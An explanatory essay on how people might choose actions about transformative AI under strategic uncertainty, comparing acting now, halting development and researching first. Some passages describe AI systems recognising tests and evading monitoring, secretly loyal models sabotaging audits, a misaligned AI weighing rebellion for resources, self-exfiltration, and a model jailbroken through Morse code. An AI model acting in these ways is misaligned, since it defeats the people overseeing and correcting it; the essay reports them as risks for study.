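# Acting on transformative AI when strategy is uncertain: which actions could change the outcome, and how individuals should choose

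## What the question is and why it is hard

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers, funders, officials and people choosing a career who take this prospect seriously want to know which actions they could take now would make its arrival go well. They disagree about the answer and about whether anyone can give one yet. An action meant to help may do nothing or make a bad outcome more likely, and the people who took it may not learn its effect until it is too late to change course.

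### The terms

The term "transformative AI" comes from *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2016 post by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. The post defines the term by the AI's effects and leaves open how the AI works. Software that automated most scientific research, and so produced a century of discoveries in a decade, would qualify, but a better translation program would not. Open Philanthropy later found that most readers took the term to mean something like the "4th industrial revolution", a far smaller change than it had meant. Its charts of human well-being and empowerment show the original industrial revolution having a much larger effect than the Black Death or either world war.

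People can't work directly on "a good outcome", so they work on intermediate goals, which are nearer aims that they expect to improve the final outcome, such as a law requiring developers to test new models before release. An intermediate goal usually rests on a theory of victory, which Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* defined as the main, high-level plan for how humanity could manage transformative AI with lasting good results. In one such theory, the leading states agree to stop training the largest models until researchers can verify that they are safe. In another, a careful developer stays ahead of its rivals and uses the lead to do safety work. A goal can be good under one theory and bad under another. For example, limits on chip exports might help the careful developer keep its lead but spoil the negotiations needed for an agreement between states.

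Strategic clarity means knowing well enough how events will unfold to say which goals are worth pursuing now. A town council that knows the river will flood within ten years can compare building a wall with moving the houses, but if it can't tell whether to expect flood or drought, it doesn't know whether to drain water or store it. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) describes two goals that are hard to judge for a similar reason. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give the advantage to states with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might bring growth and easier politics, or it might leave less time to build safeguards.

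A crucial consideration is an argument or fact that, once noticed, would reverse or greatly change a judgement about what to do. *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014) gives the example of a hiker who is working out how much water to carry and which exact bearing to follow, and then sees that the magnet in the compass has come loose, so all the earlier fine-tuning is worthless.

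Bostrom's longer example concerns public money for nanotechnology, and in it the verdict keeps turning over:

- Fund it, because it promises medicine and clean energy.
- Do not fund it, because it could also yield new weapons of mass destruction.
- Fund it after all, because someone will develop it anyway and responsible people had better get there first.
- Hold back, because the responsible people are already ahead and more money only shortens the time to prepare.
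- Push hard, because serious preparation begins only once a large project is under way, and a project that starts early runs for longer.
- Oppose it, because superintelligent AI, if it came first, could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could not do the same for AI.
- Do not oppose it openly, because that would alienate the scientists whose cooperation matters more.

Bostrom sees no reason to think the chain ends there. He suggests that ordinary life has fewer such reversals because billions of people have already tried to secure health, family and a career, and have learned from the results. Someone whose goals concern the whole future of civilisation has no comparable experience to draw on.

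A robustly good action is one that looks beneficial under most plausible accounts of how things will go. Better protection for the computers that store a powerful model is a fair candidate, because it helps whether the most likely thief is a criminal gang or a foreign government. Someone whose main fear is a single company with too much power might still object, which is why the definition requires only most accounts. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, grants in the summary of *The "most important century" blog post series* that many possible actions might make things better or worse and that it is hard to say which. In *Call to Vigilance*, he therefore asks readers to take whatever robustly good actions they can find and otherwise to get into a better position to act later.

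Good sense is not enough to find such actions, though. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* argues that the best preparations depend on which kind of transformative AI arrives first. A plan that assumes little will change until extremely advanced AI agents appear may work poorly if other AI-driven upheavals come earlier.

### Expected value and the sign of an action

The usual way to compare uncertain actions is by expected value: multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. Suppose an action gains 10 units of benefit with probability 0.6 and loses 8 with probability 0.4. Its expected value is

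0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 6 − 3.2 = +2.8.

The sign of the action is positive, meaning that its overall effect is good in expectation. If *p* is the probability of the gain, the expected value is 10*p* − 8(1 − *p*), or 18*p* − 8, which is zero at *p* = 8/18, about 0.44. Anyone whose estimate of *p* is below that should refuse the action, even though it looked worthwhile at 0.6. The expected value also turns negative if *p* stays at 0.6 but the loss is more than 15 units instead of 8. For a novel intervention in AI policy, two well-informed people could easily make estimates on opposite sides of either threshold.

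A risk of doing harm can greatly reduce a grant's expected value even when that value stays positive. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. If the chance of benefit stays the same but 20 of the 60 percentage points become a chance of losing 100 units, the expected value falls to 20 units, or one unit per $50,000, even though the big success is still twice as likely as the big failure. A funder who backs long shots can therefore tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that do damage. Open Philanthropy says it encountered this problem more often in AI governance than in some of its other fields, such as technical research on making AI systems do what their designers intend.

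### One action, step by step

Suppose a company tests whether its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, then publishes the test's method and result. This improves the final outcome only if the test measures the ability correctly and the report contains enough detail for outsiders to check it. Officials and rival developers also have to read the report, believe it, and respond with safeguards or a law. Those measures have to still matter when transformative AI arrives.

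*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. One system reliably gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, and nobody discovered this until after its release. A test that misses a danger can do harm, because a clean result may persuade a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

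If developers publish too little about their tests for dangerous AI capabilities, outsiders have little to check, but publishing too much can be dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, argues that the public cannot oversee developers without rigorous reports. Yet developers often give only thin documentation of tests they built privately, or alter a public benchmark without clearly explaining the changes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that complete transcripts help outside evaluators catch mistakes and misleading results but may also reveal hazardous information. Companies could black out sensitive passages that are not central to the result, but when the hazardous passage is itself the evidence, they have to choose between disclosing it and withholding it.

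Readers' responses are even harder to predict. Officials may ignore the report. A rival may take it as proof that the capability is within reach and speed up. A company that suffers for its candour may publish less next time, which the current rules would often allow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, describes one developer that does not commit to publishing evaluation reports and keeps discretion over what it tells governments. If a law does follow, development may shift to places with lower standards, as described above.

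The expected value can depend heavily on the reversals, as an example with invented numbers shows. If each of the five steps independently succeeds with probability 0.8, the whole chain holds about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and a benefit of 10 at the end has an expected value of about 3.3. A 5% chance that the published detail helps an attacker do 40 units of harm reduces this by 2, to about +1.3. At 10%, the total is about −0.7. Hardly anyone would have the evidence to choose between 5% and 10%. Long chains do sometimes hold, as when a foundation-funded report on Soviet nuclear weapons helped bring about the Nunn–Lugar disarmament programme of 1991, but one success is little evidence of how often they hold.

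### Three kinds of uncertainty

The company that wonders whether to publish is unsure about several different things, and what would help with one does little for another.

Transformative AI may arrive in two years or in forty, and one firm or a dozen may lead when it does. Forecasts reduce this uncertainty somewhat, and time reduces it a great deal.

It also does not know what its own action would do. Someone who knew the date of every model release for the next decade might still not know whether this particular report would lead to a law or to an imitator. Trials and the record of similar actions would normally provide evidence, but both are scarce for most proposals about transformative AI.

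People also disagree about which outcomes are good, and better forecasts would not resolve those disagreements. A slower transition may be safer, but it may also delay medical cures by a generation. People differ on how much weight to give those who are not yet born, and on whether the welfare of AI systems should count.

One can try to include everything in a single calculation by treating each possible effect of the action, and each moral view, as a possible state of the world with its own probability. This calculation can be done, but it needs many more probabilities, with less evidence for each, and it leaves out outcomes that nobody has thought of.

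### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Recent measurements suggest that there may be little time to work all this out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The use of AI in the research itself could account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar trend more cautiously. It estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks the company's AI agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, while people remain central to the work. Lifland,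 Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that unless someone deliberately slows things down, 2027 will probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human team without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, relays a warning from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems could potentially take over within 6 to 12 months, and a forecast of superintelligence by 2030 from the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel. By contrast, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. Part of this disagreement comes from different evidence, since METR's estimate concerns Anthropic and Naam uses little or no Anthropic data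 because detailed releases are lacking. A five-year study of which goals to pursue would be sensible if Naam is right, but it would come too late if Christiano's warning proves correct.

### Four answers

Some people think enough is known to act, and they advise choosing a measure that already looks sound and helping to carry it out. Others think understanding must come first, and they advise researching which goals are worth pursuing, or getting into a position to act once that is clearer. *Which questions can't we punt?* advises studying what people must decide before AI multiplies research capacity, and leaving most other strategic questions until then. DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that nobody can rank actions by their total consequences, which leaves people to choose on other grounds, such as honesty or compassion.

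## The view that enough is known to act

People who take this view argue that some measures are worth taking even without knowing how or when transformative AI will arrive, just as a port can keep open flames away from its fuel tanks without predicting which tank would catch fire. They disagree about which measures those are, and some supporters are working against each other.

### The case for acting now

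Researchers have already described the main dangers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), names four. People could lose control of AI systems that pursue their own goals. Terrorists or careless users could do enormous harm with AI, for example by making biological weapons. Great powers could go to war over AI. A harmful regime or set of values could become permanent. The research group Forethought has quite different plans from MIRI's but lists some of the same dangers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025; abstract in Forethought's *Our research*), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also warn of new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracy, and they add races for resources in space and the moral claims of digital beings. This overlap is weaker evidence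 than agreement between independent groups would be, because both groups belong to one small field and MIRI's agenda cites Forethought's researchers. But someone deciding whether to guard against AI-designed pathogens needs to know only that the danger is serious, not exactly how it ranks among the others.

Some measures also help under nearly opposite plans. The MIRI team wants the world to halt the most dangerous AI development, and it calls a US government race to superintelligence reckless. Yet it says that controls on chip exports, better protection of the most capable models, and research into what other countries' AI can do would serve both plans. Four of its priority research questions are relevant to every future it considers: how much computing power frontier AI needs, how its capabilities will grow, how large the US lead is, and how decision-makers could reach a common understanding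 of the risks.

Some opportunities to act will disappear if people wait. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* points out that engineers at AI companies have influence over their employers because they are hard to replace, and that they will lose most of it once AI systems do the research. Governments can also find and count the chips behind today's largest models, since training takes so many and few companies make them, but this gets harder as better algorithms reduce the number needed. If that number halved every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 3,100 in five years, and inspectors who looked only for very large data centres would miss it.

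The earlier example of an action that gains 10 units or loses 8 shows when this argument works. If the chance of a gain is 0.6, acting at once is worth 2.8 units. Suppose a year's study would show whether the action helps, and people would then act only if it does. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 units if the opportunity remains, so it is better than acting at once unless the chance of losing the opportunity is above 53%. If the chance of a gain is 0.9, acting at once is worth 8.2 units and waiting is worth 9 at most, so acting at once is better even if the chance of losing the opportunity is only 9%. The case for acting now therefore depends heavily on whether robustly good measures exist.

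In an online reply to Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a policy practitioner who had helped governments make long-term decisions argued that enough is known to act. Muehlhauser had written that people lacked the clarity to choose intermediate goals and that such clarity was very hard to find. The practitioner thought hardly anyone had tried to find it. Planners in forestry or risk management would begin by listing candidate goals, writing scenarios and running tabletop exercises, but the practitioner had seen very little of this in AI governance. People at several research groups had said that nobody was doing it.

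The practitioner had settled fairly easily on one goal, that the people with influence over AI should be well equipped to make decisions when a crisis comes. Policies that follow from this goal include clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI, and regulation that relies on experts and specifies outcomes. Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount of such work in private, and that it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already sympathise with its conclusions. Even the goal of a better-informed government lacked consensus, though some critics thought it unimportant rather than harmful.

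Critics who call a goal unimportant accept that pursuing it would help, and dispute only how much. People easily agree that officials should decide well in a crisis, because that goal doesn't specify what they should decide. The practitioner's experience is decent evidence that people can find harmless goals, but weak evidence that those goals would change the outcome much.

### Making AI systems safer and harder to steal

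Technical safety research aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, or at least to reveal when they don't. If a method works, a company can apply it directly to what it builds. But the method has to exist before the dangerous systems do, and keep working on systems far more capable than the ones researchers tried it on. Whether current methods will keep working is already in doubt. Developers now rely partly on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted that the main ways of auditing models would degrade further and that models would more often recognise when someone was testing them. In the same passage, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of what researchers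 should achieve before developers go past an agreed limit.

One newer idea is to train AI systems to be averse to risk. Forethought lists work on this by Elliott Thornley and MacAskill among its recent research. Suppose rebelling would give a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, a 10% chance of seizing 100 units of resources and a 90% chance of getting nothing. Rebellion would bring it 10 units on average, so an AI that maximizes its average gain would refuse an offer of 4 units to cooperate. An AI that values resources by their square root would value rebellion at 0.1 × √100 = 1 and the offer at √4 = 2, so it would accept. If such research backfires, it will most likely be by creating false confidence, as a test that misses a danger can, because training might produce an AI that only appears averse to risk.

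Independent testing and disclosure bring in people who have less reason to overlook a problem. If they find a danger, the company may fix it, or a government may step in. But outside testers need access to the real system, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes how a developer could avoid an unwelcome result by putting little effort into drawing out a model's abilities, giving outsiders a weaker version, skipping a relevant test or leaving out a finding.

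Secret loyalties are a current example. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that the head of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to that one person, such as military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. They want AI projects to audit their systems for this. But a disloyal model could sabotage an audit that AI helps run, so Forethought also proposes testing whether models could do that. Passing a disloyal system would be worse than not auditing it, because governments might then buy the system for their armies.

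A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Keeping them secure limits how many people can misuse a dangerous model and how many developers would have to agree to stop. Security must withstand foreign intelligence services, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* predicts that companies on their current path won't achieve this before they build very advanced systems. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration pledging to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

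Better protection for model weights is one of the more robust measures, but tight security can backfire between rival states. A government that cannot see into a competitor's project may assume the worst and speed up its own, or attack. The MIRI team notes that some visibility, even through spying, could make relations between rival powers more stable, so the ideal security would stop terrorists while still letting governments see each other's progress.

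### Putting limits on developers

A law can bind companies that colleagues and campaigners have failed to persuade, but for it to work, regulators must be able to tell dangerous systems from harmless ones. The MIRI team thinks regulators can't reliably do this for misalignment with current science, and so can't ban misaligned AI while allowing most other progress. That gives lawmakers a reason to use blunter rules. In September 2026, US lawmakers introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill's prospects are uncertain because Democrats did well in the midterm elections but President Trump opposes broad restrictions.

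Regulation can also strengthen the state. Stefan Torges expects governments to use frontier AI in the military, intelligence agencies and the police, where their power already faces the fewest checks. Once AI systems replace soldiers and officials, nobody may be left to refuse an unlawful order. A law that restrained companies but exempted the government could therefore make a coup more likely, even if it reduced the risk of an accident.

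People inside AI companies can influence what their employer trains and releases, and senior staff can also approach rivals. For example, The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that nobody will cross until they can understand and monitor AI better, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a small unit of text). Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. If he is using natural logarithms, a model at that level typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one half.

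Insiders also need their rivals to accept a common measure, and perplexity per token is a flawed one. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide each word into many more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total log-loss of 1,000. A model that divides the passage into 1,250 tokens has a loss per token of 0.80, while one that divides it into 1,450 has a loss of 0.69, so only the second appears to have reached the limit. Measuring the loss per character would remove this distortion, and Pachocki mentions measurements other than perplexity. In September, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) had already reported that leading figures in the industry agreed on the need to slow down but faced a harder task in doing so.

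The usual worry about insiders is that they make the company stronger. A safety researcher who makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, and her presence may reassure officials who would otherwise intervene.

Public advocacy can change what politicians think they can ignore. After Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in November 2026 about losing control to superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari reposted it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). But concern has to become a demand that a government can carry out. When world leaders at the United Nations called for a slower pace in September, the campaign group Future of Life Institute welcomed the call but asked for practical solutions (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*).

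Advocates may also frighten a government into the wrong response. An official convinced that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful may decide that his country has to build it first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers such a race likely once the US government understands what AI could mean for national security. Advocates therefore have to persuade people both that the technology is very powerful and that its builders could not control it, and the second is much harder to believe.

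An international agreement to slow or halt AI development would remove the excuse that a rival will go ahead anyway. It would work only if each side could catch the other cheating before the cheater gained a decisive advantage. The United States and China are still far from that. By September 2026, worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for their leaders' next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). That month officials discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents, but it was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA. When Trump and Xi met later in November, they agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this.

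A country that kept to an agreement while its rival secretly broke it could end up worse off than if it had never signed. How much worse depends on the size of its lead. Avi Parrack, in work that Forethought lists, thinks the United States could probably slow down without falling behind China because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI. He thinks the main risk is two setbacks at once, such as a slowdown and a failure of export controls. Agreements among allies can also make a wider agreement harder to reach. In its coverage of the ten-country declaration, VOA noted that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson had objected to closed and exclusive groupings.

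### Better judgement and more people

AI could help people reason and cooperate. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought argue for speeding up the development of tools that improve human judgement or help groups pursue shared goals. One tool would compare a public figure's past predictions and promises with what happened, so that others could judge how far to trust the next one. Another would inspect sensitive records from two governments and report only whether each had kept its promise, which could make an AI treaty easier to verify.

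The tools have to be well designed and ready before the decisions they are meant to improve, and people have to use them. Forethought expects AI assistants that manage a person's work and life to become common within a year or two, and notes that how they present information could strongly affect what their users do. A badly designed assistant in such wide use could spread one company's errors to millions of people. A tool that gathers public information could also expose military weaknesses and make a conflict more likely, so Forethought advises developers to keep to uses such as checking whether countries comply with treaties.

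Field-building means recruiting, training, connecting and paying people who work on these problems. It affects the outcome only through what those people later do, so it suits people who expect to have more time. Karnofsky thinks contact with others who share their interest is one of the biggest reasons people have come to do high-impact work. When Forethought published its list of projects, it was running a six-month fellowship on space governance for three full-time scholars. A little money can also have a large effect in neglected areas. Forethought says the whole space industry spends only tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying.

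Evidence that field-building works usually doesn't show an effect on the final outcome. Forethought reports that the career adviser 80,000 Hours called Forethought's research one of the main influences on a new ranking of the world's problems, and that an interview with MacAskill has about 140,000 views. These suggest influence on what people think and perhaps on where they work. The effect could be large if the ranking is right, but a wrong ranking leads hundreds of people into the same mistake, which is the most likely way for field-building to do harm. Field-building can also train people who then take jobs making AI more capable.

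### A portfolio of useful projects

One form of the view says that nobody needs to choose a single plan. People should start many projects, each of which looks useful on its own. Forethought's list of such projects has eight entries in rough order of enthusiasm. Besides the coordination tools, tools for collective judgement and space institute, the list includes:

- An independent organisation would test the character of AI systems, such as their honesty and what they refuse to do, and compare it with what their developers publish about them. The tests would include long conversations with real people and situations in which many AI systems interact.
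- Researchers would prepare AI to do "macrostrategy", meaning research on the largest strategic questions. Forethought thinks that having this even three to six months earlier could matter a great deal, and that users should be ready to spend far more than $100 million on running the models.
- Another organisation would check models for sabotage and hidden backdoors.
- A broker would make deals with AI systems that may be misaligned. It would never lie to them, would hold money for them in escrow and would reward those that disclosed their misalignment.
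- Machine-learning researchers would form something like an informal union, whose members would refuse to work for a company that crossed certain minimal red lines.

*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* has a longer list of priorities, which also includes preventing autocracy and developing rights for AI systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do what people can.

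A portfolio spreads the risk of being wrong. If each of eight projects had an independent 10% chance of mattering, the chance that at least one mattered would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. In practice the chances aren't independent. If the first superintelligent system escapes human control, laws about the Moon and institutions for AI rights will probably have no effect, and most of the portfolio will fail at once. Someone who thinks such an escape is likely would put nearly all their effort into preventing it.

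The list also shows more convincingly that the projects are feasible than that they are safe. Forethought warns that a researchers' union could backfire or drift from its purpose, and it is much less sure about space than about the other entries. It says less about the risks of its second choice, AI that is good at strategy, which could help a careful government but could equally help a misaligned system or an ambitious general. Forethought's staff disagree somewhat about which projects belong near the top and in what order. That disagreement matters little for a portfolio if every project is beneficial, but it matters more if some do harm.

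### The ability to halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is much more pessimistic. The MIRI team thinks companies may build superintelligence in the 2020s or 2030s with little idea of how to control it, and that by default humans would lose control and probably go extinct. If so, better forecasts and well-behaved assistants will not be enough. The team wants a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that could last decades, until researchers are justifiably confident that they can proceed safely. It admits that governments lack the political will for this now. It first asks for an Off Switch, meaning the laws, institutions and technical means that would let governments stop dangerous AI everywhere if they chose to.

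The team compares this plan with three other futures. In a US National Project, the US government takes charge of AI development and races to gain control over it worldwide. In Light-Touch, private companies continue much as they do today. Under a Threat of Sabotage, each great power holds back because the others would attack its AI projects if it went too far. The table shows the team's risk ratings and the drawbacks the team lists.

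| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Hard to implement, incomplete as a strategy, delays the benefits of AI |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High | Arms race, breaks international norms |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium | Companies race, dangerous AI spreads, few controls, cannot last |
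| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Unclear stability, possible escalation |

An emergency might prompt a Halt, such as an AI system copying itself out of its developer's computers. A short pause of months or years would come first, followed by the long moratorium. The United States might pause alone at first if its lead were large enough, but with a small lead it would need China to stop at the same time. The team thinks the hardest part would be getting decision-makers to agree. Monitoring would also become harder as better algorithms let people train dangerous models on fewer chips, and perhaps eventually on consumer hardware. The treaties that banned biological weapons and phased out ozone-depleting chemicals are encouraging precedents. The team concedes that they are imperfect, because AI will be enormously useful before it becomes too dangerous to keep developing,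 and the data centres that could train a dangerous system have many harmless uses.

The team lists seven ways the National Project could fail. China may catch up, terrorists may obtain the technology, or a war may break out. Progress may stall for lack of chips or ideas. The AI may be misaligned. The AI may not give the United States a decisive advantage, for instance because it can't overcome nuclear deterrence. Or the government may abuse its new power or be too afraid of abuse to use it. If each failure had only a 10% chance and the failures were independent, the project would avoid all seven about 48% of the time.

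Light-Touch is the easiest future to reach, since it requires no decision, but the team has seen no convincing account of how it stays safe. The most hopeful account is that companies develop defences faster than attackers develop weapons. Defences would have to stay ahead for every kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and the team expects biological weapons to be much easier to make than to stop. The Threat of Sabotage depends on each side being able to see what the other is doing and disrupt it in time. The victim of each attack also learns how to prevent the next one, so the threat may weaken. Even if the threat held, it would not keep two peaceful countries from rushing towards superintelligence for economic reasons.

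The table favours the Halt partly because the Halt's low ratings describe a world that has managed to halt, while the ratings for the National Project include the many ways that project could go wrong. Someone deciding whether to campaign for a Halt has to consider what happens if the campaign fails. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% after a successful Halt and 40% if companies continue as they are, and the campaign has a one-in-five chance of success. If failure changes nothing, campaigning lowers the overall risk from 40% to 33%. If failure makes things worse, for example by driving development into secret military projects, campaigning still reduces the overall risk as long as the risk after failure stays below about 49%. On these invented numbers, campaigning is a good bet even though it will probably fail. Someone who thinks the risk is 8% if companies continue would reach a different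 answer, because campaigning would then raise the overall risk if failure pushed that 8% up to just 9%.

The Off Switch is easier to defend than the Halt, because people can value the ability to stop without agreeing that anyone should use it. The same monitoring would help against terrorists and stolen models. But the Off Switch would also give somebody the power to shut down AI projects across the world, and the team accepts that a government could abuse this. It proposes a treaty with the same obligations for every country and shared enforcement. That would be safer than leaving control to one state, but it makes it harder to get countries to agree.

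### Confidence in opposite directions

An engineer who joins a leading AI company to make it safer and a campaigner who tries to shut that company down may both say that enough is known to act. If each is 80% sure of doing good, and at most one of them can be right, at least one is overconfident. An observer with no reason to favour either should give each at most a 50% chance of being right, which by the calculation above is well below the level at which acting now is clearly better than waiting to learn more.

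One reply is that the two approaches are compatible. Insiders can provide evidence of danger and work out limits that a regulator could enforce, while campaigners create the pressure to adopt them. Pachocki's proposal and Ansari's demand for a pause appeared within days of each other, and both would restrict the same companies. Some groups already combine the approaches. Forethought advises staff at frontier companies and also wants researchers to be ready to boycott those companies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks how AI companies could argue for an Off Switch and help build it.

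This answers only part of the objection. An insider who works on monitoring may well help a campaigner's cause, but one whose work lets the company release a stronger model sooner does not. Campaigners can reply that such an insider is improving a system that nobody will be able to control, and that making it more useful brings the danger closer. The insider can reply that somebody will build it anyway, and that a company without careful people would build it worse. Who is right depends on how hard it is to align advanced AI and whether governments could stop its development.

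On the first question, the MIRI team suggests looking at easier problems of the same kind. If developers can't keep users from tricking a model into breaking its own rules, they will probably also fail to give a more powerful one the subtler goals that safety requires. Success at the easier problem would be only weak evidence for the insiders' view, since a system can resist trickery and still have the wrong goals. The second question is harder to test in advance. Until there is better evidence on both, the people in this dispute have stronger grounds for the measures they all support, such as protecting weights from terrorists and learning to monitor large data centres, than for those they disagree about.

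## The view that understanding must come first

Some people conclude from such a dispute that both sides have started too early. They think people should first find out which goals would help, or prepare to act once somebody has found out. Many people working on AI governance held this view in the late 2010s, and two of its main advocates have since moved away from it.

### The argument

Carrick Flynn argued for this view in 2017, when he managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. He said that nobody can say with confidence which intermediate goals, such as a national AI laboratory or strict liability for accidents, would help, or even which would do no harm. Because a mistaken policy is hard to undo, he thought that researching the right direction, and preparing for when it becomes clear, should achieve more than campaigning for any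 particular policy.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody can tell good goals from bad ones. Flynn had heard thoughtful people argue, with at least minimal plausibility, that openness, competition law and public attention to AI's dangers might do harm, and that invasive surveillance and more concentrated industries might do good. They were exploring ideas and held none of these positions firmly. But if such arguments are even possible, rules of thumb that work in other areas of policy may mislead people on AI.

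Flynn allowed a few exceptions. He thought governments could safely fund research on AI safety, commit to developing AI for the common good, and avoid an arms race. He tentatively added joint research projects between governments, based in neutral countries. A reader of his draft replied that a big new project might leak information and make AI a political issue, and that governments could instead subsidise existing developers that allowed inspections. People who agree that an arms race would be bad may still not know whether a particular proposal to prevent one would help.

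A campaigner who has just won a law will find it hard to win the opposite law a year later, and states find it much easier to start an arms race than to stop one. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give an example of how quickly a rule can go out of date. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. The governor had vetoed the bill, but if he had signed it, lawmakers would have needed a new bill to change the threshold.

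Flynn called the missing work "disentanglement research", which tackles problems so new that people haven't settled the basic concepts, questions or methods. One such problem is working out the possible paths to advanced AI and how the best policy differs between them. AI might improve piecemeal, as industrial machinery did, or jump from roughly present abilities to superhuman ones. Leading thinkers who had debated this struggled even to explain their views to one another, partly because terms such as "AGI" were so vague. A good classification of scenarios would let people say that a policy helps in two of them and harms in a third. Flynn expected each advance to open up manageable questions for dozens or hundreds of other researchers, whose answers would give officials and campaigners something definite to push for.

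His conclusion also depends on the research succeeding in time. Flynn's experience gave him little reason for confidence. He had tried this kind of research and failed, had watched abler people struggle, and knew no way to recognise talent for it except a record of doing it. Research that would multiply the value of everyone else's work may still be worth little in expectation if almost nobody can do it.

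Flynn told most of his readers, including extremely talented ones, that they probably couldn't contribute directly for the time being. He advised them to study relevant subjects, build a career in a position of influence, especially in the US federal government, and stay in touch with others who cared about the problem. A great many people might have to act at once within a short period, so the ability to move quickly would be valuable. People with a talent for administration could start immediately, since his institute alone had four such jobs to fill. One reader objected that if you explain an urgent problem to people and then tell them they probably can't help, most of them will give up. Flynn later marked the argument "No longer endorsed". The label has no explanation attached, so it is weak evidence against any particular part of the argument.

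### Why a large funder struggled to spend its money

Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, ran into the same difficulty. The foundation had made such grants since about 2015 and wanted to spend faster, but it couldn't find enough opportunities with a high expected return. In 2021 he gave three reasons for this.

Few people shared the foundation's aim. Its AI grants rested on longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to how their actions affect the distant future. Muehlhauser estimated that a few thousand people in the world were mainly longtermist, compared with some 700,000 registered Libertarian voters in the United States. Only some of those longtermists had the skills and interest for AI governance. The foundation also lacked strategic clarity, and it struggled to define research projects that would improve this clarity even if the researchers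 weren't thinking about the distant future.

These problems make one another worse. A funder that knows which goals help can pay anyone who pursues them effectively, whatever their reasons. Without that knowledge, a funder has to rely on the few people who share its aim to find out which goals help. It could hire outsiders if it could give them a well-defined question, but defining the question requires much of the understanding that the funder wanted their work to provide.

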